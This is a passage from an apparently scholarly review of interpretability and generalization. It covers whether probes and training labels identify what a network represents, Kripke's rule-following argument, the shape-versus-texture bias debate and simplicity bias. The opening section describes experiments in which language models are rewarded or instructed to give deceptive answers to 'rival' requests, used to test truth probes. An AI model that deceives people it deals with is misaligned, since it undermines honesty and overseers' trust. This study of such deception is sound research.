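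A perfect score also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Jayabahu added the second probe's direction to the activations of the rewarded Gemma model, at strengths up to 1.35 times the typical length of the activation vector. At most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In the rewarded Qwen model, a stronger push produced truthful answers on 56.9% of the rival trials whose bit was 1. But the push was the same on every trial, so it might just have made the answer "1" more likely, whatever the bit was.

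### Two probes that pass the same test

Another experiment gives more direct evidence that ally trials don't determine which property the probe tracks. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using 15 different wordings and leaving the model's weights unchanged. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording and kept it fixed for the other 14. For comparison, Jayabahu also fitted a new probe on the ally trials of each wording.

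On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs for the true bit ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. The gap was largest for the wording with an instruction to apply the rule to every rival request without exception. For that wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same activations, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. A researcher who saw only the refitted probes' results might have concluded that this wording reversed how the model represents the truth.

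A frozen probe can still be wrong, however. Jayabahu fitted a probe on both kinds of trial with a stated bit, then applied it unchanged to trials with an inferred bit. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in the rewarded Gemma model, while refitted probes reached 1.000 on the same task.

### Three claims about indeterminacy

These results support the claim that the labels do not identify the property. This claim is about the data and follows from the agreement of the labels alone, so it holds even if training always produces the same result. For example, the penalty on large weights in Jayabahu's probes can select a single best direction, but the labels don't determine whether to call that direction truth or the prescribed answer.

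A separate claim is that **we do not know which property the trained state follows**. This claim concerns the researcher's evidence, so further tests can make it false without changing the network. Showing the cow network a cow on sand would reveal its response, but the training labels would remain as uninformative as before.

The strongest claim is that **there is no fact about which property the state represents**. If that is true, even complete knowledge of the network would not give an answer. The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now has to work out 68 + 57. Kripke's skeptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus":

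*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

All the person's past sums fit both functions, but for the new sum plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the skeptic allows perfect access to every fact about the person's mind and behavior. On the usual reading, the skeptic is therefore claiming that none of these facts settles what the person meant, not that we can't find out. Kripke considered the conclusion that nobody means anything by any word "insane and intolerable", and looked for a way to live with the argument without accepting that conclusion.

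Theories that base content on biological function have a milder form of the problem. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, they allow several contents where science and common sense support only one. Its example is a type of neuron that might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. Most philosophers count this indeterminacy against a theory, but Bergman (2024) argues that some of it is acceptable and examines how much and what kind.

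The first claim does not imply the third. Tests with photographs of a cow on sand and a horse on grass can favor "cow" over "grass" as a cluster's content, even though the training labels favored neither. The case for indeterminacy is stronger when both photographs fall into the cluster, because researchers could then know exactly how the network responds and still disagree about the content.

### What trained networks do on new inputs

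The most direct reply to the fourth view is that a trained network has definite dispositions. Its weights determine an output for each input, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with 270 small transformers that classified strings of up to 40 parentheses. Two rules fitted every training example. One accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The other also requires correct nesting, so that no closing parenthesis comes before its partner. The training data contained no strings that satisfy only the first rule, such as ")(".

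All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. On strings that separated the rules, most networks fell into two groups, one for each rule. A small third group used neither rule and accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. They did not use this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have misclassified half the negative examples. A conflict test can therefore reveal a definite disposition that the experimenter hadn't considered.

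Li and colleagues could also often tell which rule a network would follow without testing it on a conflicting string. In some networks, parts of the attention mechanism distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones, which the nesting rule forbids. Networks with this pattern on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to conflicting ones. A network's internal states can therefore provide evidence of which rule it follows, even when the labels don't identify the rule. But the researchers needed conflict tests on many other networks to establish the link between the pattern and the rule. The pattern was also not always part of how the network applied the rule, since disrupting one version of it made networks follow the nesting rule more often.

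A network can have definite dispositions without following a rule that people would recognize. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained language models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both a grammatical rule and a simpler word-order rule. On sentences where the rules gave different results, most six-layer models consistently followed the grammatical rule, and some followed the word-order rule. The three-layer models clustered around 70% agreement with the grammatical rule, so they applied neither rule consistently.

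Kripke objected that a person has dispositions only for numbers small enough to think about, so a version of quus could still differ from addition beyond them. This objection is weaker for a network with a fixed input size, because the network can have a disposition for every possible input. There are about 2.2 trillion strings of 1 to 40 parentheses, and each of Li and colleagues' networks gives a definite answer to every one. Its behavior on longer strings is undefined unless someone changes the network.

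Kripke's other objection, that dispositions include mistakes but don't show which responses are the mistakes, is harder to answer. This is the disjunction problem again. Appealing to dispositions therefore answers the claim that we can't know what a network responds to, but doesn't fully answer the claim that there is no fact about what it represents.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models and reject the appeal to dispositions. They ask what justifies assuming that a disposition learned on one range of inputs extends correctly to another. In their tests, models added numbers almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. This is good evidence that a model can succeed on sums of familiar length without having learned addition. It does not count against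 the models having definite dispositions, because their answers to the longer sums revealed what those dispositions were.

### Whether learning biases decide the matter

Another reply is that training depends on more than labels. The architecture, the initial weights and the optimization method all make some functions easier to learn than others. If these biases strongly favor tracking the cow, the data and the learning procedure together can determine which property the network tracks, even though the data alone don't.

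The philosopher David Lewis gave a similar answer to Kripke. Lewis argued that addition is a better candidate than quus for what "plus" means, because adding large numbers continues what the person did before, whereas following quus requires doing something different. On this view, past use does not have to rule out quus, because addition is already the more natural meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions.

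Researchers can identify a learning bias without a theory of naturalness by training many networks and counting how many learn each rule. However, the counts don't support a single ranking of rules from simple to complex. Li and colleagues found that weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, made networks with one or three layers more likely to count parentheses but made two-layer networks more likely to check the nesting. The one-layer networks never learned the nesting rule.

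A bias can also favor the unintended property. Barman and colleagues reviewed six ways of biasing models toward addition and found that many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but none eliminated the collapse. Some biases are too weak to determine which rule a network learns. In Li and colleagues' two- and three-layer networks, the random seed also influenced the rule, so a researcher who knows the training data and the architecture may still have to test each trained network separately.

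## Whether shape-texture conflict images measure what a network relies on

The best-known test of what image classifiers rely on uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Researchers now disagree about what the results mean.

The test grew out of an older question about whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, recognize objects by shape or by texture. A common explanation of their success was that they combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. But CNNs could still classify images with a scrambled layout and did badly on sketches, which suggested that they mostly recognized textures such as fur.

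### The 2018 experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tried to decide between these explanations. Four CNNs trained on ImageNet did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. However, the networks had never seen such images in training, so they might have failed because the images were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made conflict images that look more like natural ones:

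1. They collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, such as bear, bottle, cat, clock and elephant. They also collected 48 textures, three per category. The texture of an animal was a patch of skin or fur, and the texture of a manufactured object was usually many copies of it side by side. They kept only images that all four networks classified correctly.
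2. They combined each chosen object with a texture by style transfer. This method adjusts an image until its activations in a trained network resemble those of the object photograph, while certain statistics of the activations resemble those of the texture. The statistics are sums over all positions *p*, *G*<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>p</sub> *F*<sub>i</sub>(*p*) *F*<sub>j</sub>(*p*), where *F*<sub>i</sub>(*p*) is the activation of feature *i* at position *p*. They record which features occur together but not where.
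3. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. In 80 of these the two categories were the same, which left 1,200 real conflicts.
4. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right answer. For the networks, the researchers translated ImageNet's 1,000 classes into the same 16 categories.

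They summarized the answers as a ratio, now usually called the shape bias:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Given a cat with an elephant's skin, people usually answered "cat" and the networks usually answered "elephant". Another ten people, asked to ignore the shapes and name the textures, still gave many shape answers.

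Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. The random styles decorrelate texture from class in the training data. The new network's shape bias was 81%. To check that local texture had become uninformative, they also trained BagNets, which can only combine evidence from small patches. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only 10.0% of the stylized ones.

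The stylized network also classified most kinds of distorted images more accurately than the original did, though not blurred ones. So a ResNet-50 can learn to classify by shape, and the original's texture preference comes from its training data. But these results don't show how the original network classifies ordinary photographs.

### What changes the ratio

Hermann and colleagues, who found that probes could decode shape from texture-biased networks, also studied which parts of ordinary training produce the bias. One is random cropping, which trains the network on random pieces of each photograph, some as small as 8% of the image. A small piece of a cat photograph can show fur without showing the cat's outline. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

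Distorting the training images had a larger effect. The table shows how three ResNet-50 networks classified the conflict images from 2018. The "neither" column is what remains after subtracting the shape and texture classifications.

| Training | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With color distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 44.4% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
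| Also with larger crops, more frequent distortion and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The training objective mattered less. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far an image had been rotated, froze its convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on top. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a network trained on class labels. Almost the whole difference came from texture answers, which the rotation-trained network gave for 29.8% of the images and the label-trained network for 48.2%. Their rates of shape answers were similar, at 14.2% and 13.5%. A network can therefore have a higher shape bias because it is worse at recognizing textures, even if it is no better at recognizing shapes.

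The ratio also leaves out every image in the "neither" column, where the network's answer matched neither cue. For the ordinary network, that is about 40% of the images, so the 19.5% figure describes only its answers on the other 60%.

### Higher scores in newer models

Many later models follow shape more often. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested six large models on the 2018 images after training a linear ImageNet classifier on top of each. Three were versions of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and all three significantly preferred shape. The other three were versions of OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned images. One of these significantly preferred shape, and two did not differ significantly from an even split. Language guidance during training seems to have a similar effect in smaller models. *Language Guidance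 for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift from texture toward shape on a separate set of conflict images.

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, ResNet-50, on images that began blurred, low in contrast and nearly colorless, like a newborn's view, and gradually became clearer. The most shape-biased version scored 0.94 for shape bias after training on 280,000 images and 0.90 after training on 1.5 million, compared with 0.32 and 0.34 after ordinary training on the same images. The 0.94 and 0.90 scores were higher than those of all the other models they tested, including large vision-language models.

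Lu and colleagues also found that a high shape bias doesn't guarantee good shape recognition. They tested networks on scenes whose parts together form a hidden shape. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images, which has a high shape bias, named the hidden shape in 14.3% of the scenes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 36.2% for their own network. GPT-4o scored 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2%, even though they were prompted to look for a shape. Both models are old by now, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

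Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, separated the two abilities more cleanly. They made each pair of images by arranging the same 16 square pieces in two ways, so that one image shows a wolf, for example, and the other an elephant. A model therefore can't identify the animal from the pieces alone. It gets credit for a pair only if it names both objects correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would get both right in about 1 of 81 pairs.

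Of two vision transformers with similar ImageNet accuracy, one trained on class labels got 23.6% of the anagram pairs right, and one trained to match images with text got 77.8%. Training on stylized images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. BagNets scored at most 5.5%, so models can't easily solve the pairs by inspecting the seams between neighboring pieces. Across 86 models, the correlation between the anagram score and shape bias was 0.64. The anagram score predicted whether a model would follow the object instead of its background better than shape bias did, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.32 respectively.

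### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

A network can score high on one measure of shape use and low on another because the two measure different properties. **Preference** is which cue determines the answer when two cues conflict. **Reliance** is how much accuracy on natural images falls when a cue is missing. **Sensitivity** is how well the network can name the class from one cue alone.

Suppose a network adds up points for each class. In a photograph of a cat, the fur contributes 4 points to "cat" and the shape contributes 3. An elephant's skin contributes 4 points to "elephant". The network outputs the class with the most points if that total reaches a threshold, which represents competition from other classes.

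| Image | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat (7 points) | Cat | Cat |
| Cat without its fur texture (3 points) | Cat | No answer |
| Cat's fur without its shape (4 points) | Cat | No answer |
| Cat's shape with elephant skin (3 against 4) | Elephant | No answer |

The low-threshold network follows texture in every conflict, so its shape bias is 0. It is sensitive to both cues but does not rely on texture, because it recognizes the cat equally well without it. The high-threshold network relies completely on both cues but is not sensitive to either one alone. Its shape bias is undefined, because it never gives a shape or texture answer to a conflict image.

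If an image contains only two cues, removing one is the same as showing the other alone. Real photographs also contain color and background, so a network may recognize a cat without its fur texture but fail to recognize its bare outline. Reliance and sensitivity therefore need separate tests.

### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the 2018 experiment measured preference and that researchers wrongly took the result to show reliance. It also criticizes the experiment's design. The textures include colors and pieces of shape. For example, the "chair" texture contains recognizable parts of chairs. Style transfer spreads the texture across the whole image, including the background, so the texture covers a larger area than the object. The response icons showed people the outlines of objects, which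 may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

A control experiment in the 2018 study gives some support to the second criticism. Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias was weaker with these images. However, they considered the images harder to interpret because shape and texture are less distinct in them. The effect of the icons is still unknown. Burgert and colleagues used written labels in their own experiment, but didn't show people the conflict images again.

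Their alternative is a set of suppression tests on 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories. They cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed color by converting the photographs to grayscale. Twenty people took part, and nobody saw the same photograph twice. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained.

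| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when images lacked texture and nearly three quarters when they lacked local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape and that CNNs have no inherent texture bias. Better training of the same architecture considerably reduced this reliance on local shape. ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial images depended much more on texture, and those trained on medical images generally depended more on color.

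These results strongly suggest that a standard ResNet-50 doesn't need fine texture to recognize ordinary objects. They are weaker evidence that shape matters more than texture, because the tests didn't remove equal amounts of each. Burgert and colleagues measured how much shape and texture each method leaves, on a scale where 1 is the unaltered image. With nearly the same settings as in the main experiment, the bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left 0.18 of the shape. A network that used both cues equally could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle than from the filter.

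Shuffling also damages more than shape, because it cuts through any pattern larger than a piece and creates new edges where pieces meet. The researchers' texture measures score shuffled images at 1.00, meaning that texture is entirely intact. But one measure compares contrast within small windows and the other compares the share of fine detail in the whole image, so neither detects whether a larger pattern has been cut up. Both are also capped at 1, so they can't register fine detail that the new edges add.

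Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of the edges separately by drawing the grid lines of a shuffled image onto the intact photograph. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with only the lines and 0.07 with the pieces shuffled, while ConvNeXt V2 scored 0.91 and 0.35. The lines alone lowered ResNet-50's score substantially, though shuffling lowered it much further. Part of its apparent reliance on local shape at this grid size is therefore probably sensitivity to artificial edges. The researchers acknowledge this kind of artifact, and also that modern training often includes distortions similar to those in the test.

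The choice of photographs may also have reduced the measured reliance on texture. The researchers mostly picked photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. These probably contained plenty of evidence for the right class. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell on average to 62% of its original level when texture was reduced and to 24% when local shape was disrupted. Texture mattered more in this test than in the first, though naming one of 1,000 classes is also harder than naming one of 16. Local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall.

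The results also agree with the 2018 study more than the two papers' titles suggest. The photographs are 224 pixels wide, so the pieces are about 75 pixels wide in the 3-by-3 grid and 37 in the 6-by-6 grid. The standard ResNet-50 usually recognized an object from the larger shuffled pieces but rarely from the smaller ones. It apparently needs structure larger than fine texture but doesn't need the object's overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues had contrasted local textures with *global* shapes. Shapes such as wheels can form a texture when many appear together, so much of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape would look like texture in that contrast.

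### Showing one cue at a time

Kim and colleagues object to the conflict images on other grounds. For each class, they compared how well networks recognized it from the shape and texture cues in these images with how well they recognized it from silhouettes and edge drawings. Performance on the drawings was related to performance on both cues. It should have been related only to performance on the shape cue if style transfer separated the cues cleanly, so some shape had leaked into the textures. Performance on the shape cue was related mainly to performance on the edge drawings and not the silhouettes, which suggests that the cue conveys local contours better than the whole outline.

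The two cues are also unequal. In some images, such as a keyboard covered in elephant skin, the shape almost disappears. When 22 people had to name both cues, they got the shape right in 78% of cases and the texture in 42%. Kim and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (*P* − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *P* is how often two people give the same answer, and *P*<sub>e</sub> is how often they would do so by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. If people used 16 categories equally often, a kappa of 0.29 would mean that two people gave the same answer for a texture only about a third of the time. So the 95.9% shape bias measured in people in 2018 may be partly due to textures they couldn't identify.

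Kim and colleagues also object to the ratio. A network that gives shape answers to 8% of the images and texture answers to 2% has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one that gives 80% and 20%, although the second recognizes ten times as many cues. Restricting the answers to 16 categories can also make a network look more successful than it is. If its first choice among the 1,000 classes is "rabbit", its second is "cat", and only "cat" is a permitted answer, the test counts "cat" as its answer.

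Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, doesn't use conflict images. Each image contains only one cue, and the benchmark uses different categories for the two:

- **Shape images** come from ten categories with a distinctive form, such as hourglass, clock and iPod. Software separates the object from its background, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black.
- **Texture images** come from ten categories with a distinctive surface, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. Software cuts patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranges them.

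Each category has 300 source photographs, and people checked the finished images. In a test, 66 people identified shapes with 99% accuracy and textures with 87%, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80.

The score depends on where the network ranks the correct class among all its classes. If *r*<sub>i</sub> is the rank of the correct class for image *i*, then for *N* images

sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1/*r*<sub>i</sub>

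For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 100 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. A network therefore gets partial credit for nearly recognizing an object. Kim and colleagues report separate sensitivities for shape and texture, along with their ratio.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on the 2018 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet with 9-pixel patches | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
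| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50, stylized and ordinary images | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| CMT-B, which combines convolution and attention | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The BagNet is a useful check because it sees only tiny patches, so it should recognize textures but not outlines. The ordinary ResNet-50 is almost equally sensitive to both cues, even though it follows texture in more than three quarters of the conflict images that it classifies by either shape or texture.

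The measures disagree most clearly about adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small changes designed to mislead it. The strongest version more than tripled ResNet-50's shape bias but lowered its sensitivity to shape. Doshi and colleagues found that adversarial training also raised shape bias in their experiments but left the anagram score unchanged. Two very different tests therefore suggest that the increase in shape bias did not come from better shape recognition.

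REFINED-BIAS shows shapes as white contours on a black background, which are unlike the photographs in ImageNet. The same problem led Geirhos and colleagues to use conflict images. Kim and colleagues reduce it by choosing classes that networks can recognize from one cue, but average accuracy across the CNNs was still only 46% for shapes and 63% for textures. People found the shapes easier, so the two halves of the benchmark are not equally hard for people and networks.

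The choice of categories limits the conclusions even more. A ResNet-50 that recognizes hourglasses from their outlines and strawberries from their surfaces might use either cue for a cat, which has a distinctive shape and distinctive fur. The benchmark doesn't include the same object in both forms, so its ratio compares performance on different objects.

Kim and colleagues' main evidence that the benchmark works also depends on this choice. They expected four families of training methods to raise ResNet-50's preference for shape and adversarial training to leave it unchanged. REFINED-BIAS gave all five expected results, whereas the conflict images and Burgert and colleagues' measure did not. But these expectations are assumptions about what the training methods do, so a measure that contradicts them isn't necessarily wrong. When Kim and colleagues used categories without one distinctive cue,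 none of the four expected increases was statistically significant, and adversarial training had a significant effect. They take this as a reason to use distinctive categories. It also means the conclusions may not apply to most things that networks classify.

### Shape is also a cue

All these measures compare features of an image. An object's outline and the arrangement of its parts are proximal cues, just as its texture is. A statue of a cow has the shape of a cow, while a real cow lying behind a fence may show almost none of the usual outline. A network that classifies perfectly by shape could therefore label the statue a cow and fail to recognize the real cow.

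Conflict images can't show whether a network tracks the category, because they have no correct category. A picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin shows neither animal. A network that answers "cat" follows the same cue as most people, but their choice doesn't make "cat" the correct answer.

Shape is often the better cue for animals and tools, because it remains visible when lighting or surface changes. But guacamole has no standard outline, and texture almost defines farmland in aerial photographs. A network that tracked categories would have to give more weight to shape for some and to texture for others, so a high overall shape bias could be a sign of error.

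Evidence that a network tracks a category would have to come from real members of that category whose cues vary. A test for cows could include cows in unusual poses, with shaved or muddy coats, partly hidden, or against unfamiliar backgrounds, as well as cow-shaped objects that aren't cows.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the dispute is settled, because some of the conclusions concern different quantities and can all be true. A standard ResNet-50 can classify by texture more often than by shape when the two conflict, still recognize natural photographs that have lost some of their texture, and be about equally sensitive to selected shapes and textures. Researchers still disagree about whether it relies more on shape or on texture when it classifies ordinary photographs, and about how much the artifacts of each test have distorted the answer.

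Researchers could first test the measures on networks whose reliance on shape and texture they already know. They could train some networks on images where only shape predicts the class, others where only texture does, and others where both do to a known degree. A valid measure should rank these networks correctly by how much they rely on shape. BagNets are one such case for texture, but the comparison lacks a network forced to use shape and networks that rely on both in known proportions.

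The next step would be to apply all three kinds of test to the same networks and objects. For each photograph of a cat, researchers would need separate versions with weaker texture, weaker shape, only one cue, and conflicting cues. Each altered image should have a control with similar artifacts but an intact cue, as in the grid-line experiment. Researchers should also report how often the network's answer matches neither cue.

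Both the conflict and suppression tests should vary the strength of each cue in small steps. The conflict test would then show how strong a shape has to be before the network follows it instead of the texture, and the suppression test would show how accuracy falls as equal amounts of each cue are removed. If removing shape still lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy more than removing texture did, Burgert and colleagues would be right about what the network relies on. If the difference disappeared or reversed, their result would mostly reflect how thoroughly the shuffle destroys shape.

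However, researchers need a standard for "equal amounts", and their choice affects the result. If they match the cues by how well people recognize them, the test compares the network with people. If they match them by how well the network itself recognizes them, they remove any difference in sensitivity and measure only which cue the network weights more in a conflict. Matching by pixel statistics avoids both problems, but those statistics may not correspond to what people or networks can use. A finding would be convincing if it held under all three standards. If it changed with the standard, that would show that "texture bias" has no single value for that network.

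## What decides which of two correlated properties a network learns

A network may follow texture because texture helped it classify its training photographs, or because its architecture and training method make texture easy to learn. In the fourth view's central cases, the architecture and training method determine which property the network learns, while the second view gives more weight to the balance of the training data. Experimenters can separate these influences by changing the cues in the training data while keeping the architecture and training method fixed, or the reverse.

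### A pattern and three symbols

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, built black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels in three classes. Each image contains two cues of exactly 27 pixels each, and either cue is enough to identify the class. One cue is a pattern of scattered pixels, spread evenly in the first class, concentrated in the center in the second and in a corner in the third. The other is three small symbols at random positions, with one "+" and two "x" in the first class, two "+" and one "x" in the second, and three "+" in the third.

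The table shows the accuracy of networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. Guessing would give 33%.

| Training images | Tested on both cues | Tested on pattern alone | Tested on symbols alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues | 97.5% | 96.2% | 33.3% |
| Pattern alone | 79.2% | 99.3% | 33.5% |
| Symbols alone | 67.9% | 38.7% | 100% |
| Both cues, 23% of patterns misleading | 96.3% | 77.4% | 85.0% |

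The network could learn the symbols perfectly when they were the only cue, but learned nothing useful about them when the pattern was also present. Its failure on images with only symbols might be because they look unlike its training images, but a conflict test gave the same result. When 23% of the test images had a pattern from the wrong class, the network scored 75.6%, close to what it would score by always following the pattern.

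The last row shows that the data can change this. With misleading patterns in training, the same architecture learned both cues.

Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that training settles on whichever solution it reaches sooner. Learning the symbols alone took 849 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the pattern alone. But they define the more abstract cue as the one that takes longer to learn, so using speed to explain why networks favor the less abstract cue is partly circular. Speed probably doesn't fully explain the preference, either. With misleading patterns, the network reached 85% on the symbols in about 70 passes, not many more than the 46 it needed when both cues were reliable. When both were reliable, learning the pattern may have removed so much of the error that learning the symbols could reduce it little further.

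Networks with up to ten hidden layers behaved similarly. But all of them were fully connected, so their design didn't help them treat a "+" in one place like a "+" in another. A convolutional network might learn the symbols more easily.

### Simplicity bias

Learning time is known only after training. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure of a feature's simplicity that doesn't depend on learning time. They count the fewest straight pieces needed in a decision boundary that classifies as well as possible using that feature alone. For a feature that is a single number, one cut separates the classes if all the negative examples lie below zero and all the positive ones above, but four cuts are needed if the classes alternate in five bands along the number line.

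In one dataset, each example had one simple feature and 49 complex five-band features, and every feature predicted the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values among the examples, so that it no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features at once affected neither performance nor how strongly the network favored its answers. The result was the same with 249 complex features. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, so they had enough capacity to learn them.

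They proved that the bias arises in networks with one hidden layer trained on a reduced version of this dataset. Each example has one simple feature, one three-band feature and *d* − 2 features of pure noise. After training, a hidden neuron's weight on the simple feature exceeds its weight on the three-band feature by a factor that grows roughly as √*d*.

The bias can also lower accuracy. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it allowed only 95% accuracy, and left a set of seven-band features that predicted the label perfectly. Small networks still used only the simple feature and reached 94–95% accuracy on new examples, even after a search over learning rates and other settings. Their accuracy on the training examples was 98% or more, which is higher than the simple feature allows, so they had apparently memorized many of the examples it got wrong instead of learning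 the seven-band features.

Here the data favored the complex features, but the learner still relied on the simple one, whereas misleading patterns in 23% of images were enough to make Wolnitza and Dellen's network learn the symbols. These results are compatible because the experiments differed in the difficulty of the cues and the number of exceptions. Together, they rule out the claims that networks always learn the most predictive feature or always learn the simplest one.

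It is less clear how far the result extends to photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers had demonstrated extreme simplicity bias on semi-synthetic data because they had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate "grass" from "sand" requires first deciding what the feature is. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious cues such as backgrounds are simple.

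### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measured how a network trades reliability against ease. (Katherine Hermann also led the work on texture bias and on pictures of letters described earlier.) They distinguish two quantities. A feature's **predictivity** is how reliably it indicates the label. Its **availability** covers whatever makes a network more likely to use it than its predictivity would justify. To vary the two independently, they generated each example as follows:

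1. Choose a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Draw two hidden numbers, *z*<sub>s</sub> for the potential shortcut and *z*<sub>c</sub> for the core feature, from a normal distribution with means *y*μ<sub>s</sub> and *y*μ<sub>c</sub>, variances of 1 and covariance σ. The sign of each number is the best guess at the label from that feature alone, so its predictivity is ρ<sub>i</sub> = *P*(*y* = sign(*z*<sub>i</sub>)). Setting μ<sub>i</sub> = √2 erf<sup>−1</sup>(2ρ<sub>i</sub> − 1) produces the desired value. A predictivity of 0.9, for example, requires a mean of 1.28.
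3. Turn each number into a vector *e*<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub>*w*<sub>i</sub>*z*<sub>i</sub>, where *w*<sub>i</sub> is a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. The factor α<sub>i</sub>, called amplification, makes the feature larger, as if it filled more of a picture.
4. Optionally pass *e*<sub>i</sub> through a random network with η<sub>i</sub> layers, which makes the feature harder to recover. They call this nesting.
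5. Add the two vectors. The sum is the input *x* that the network sees.

Some use of the shortcut is correct, because it carries information that the core feature lacks. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 and a covariance of 0.6, the ideal classifier weights the shortcut and the core feature in proportion to μ<sub>s</sub> − σμ<sub>c</sub> and μ<sub>c</sub> − σμ<sub>s</sub>, or about 0.27 to 0.66. Amplification doesn't affect these weights, since an ideal classifier can divide it out. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the ideal. They test it at *n* = 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two hidden numbers, record ŷ<sub>i</sub> = 1 for a positive answer and 0 for a negative one, and compute

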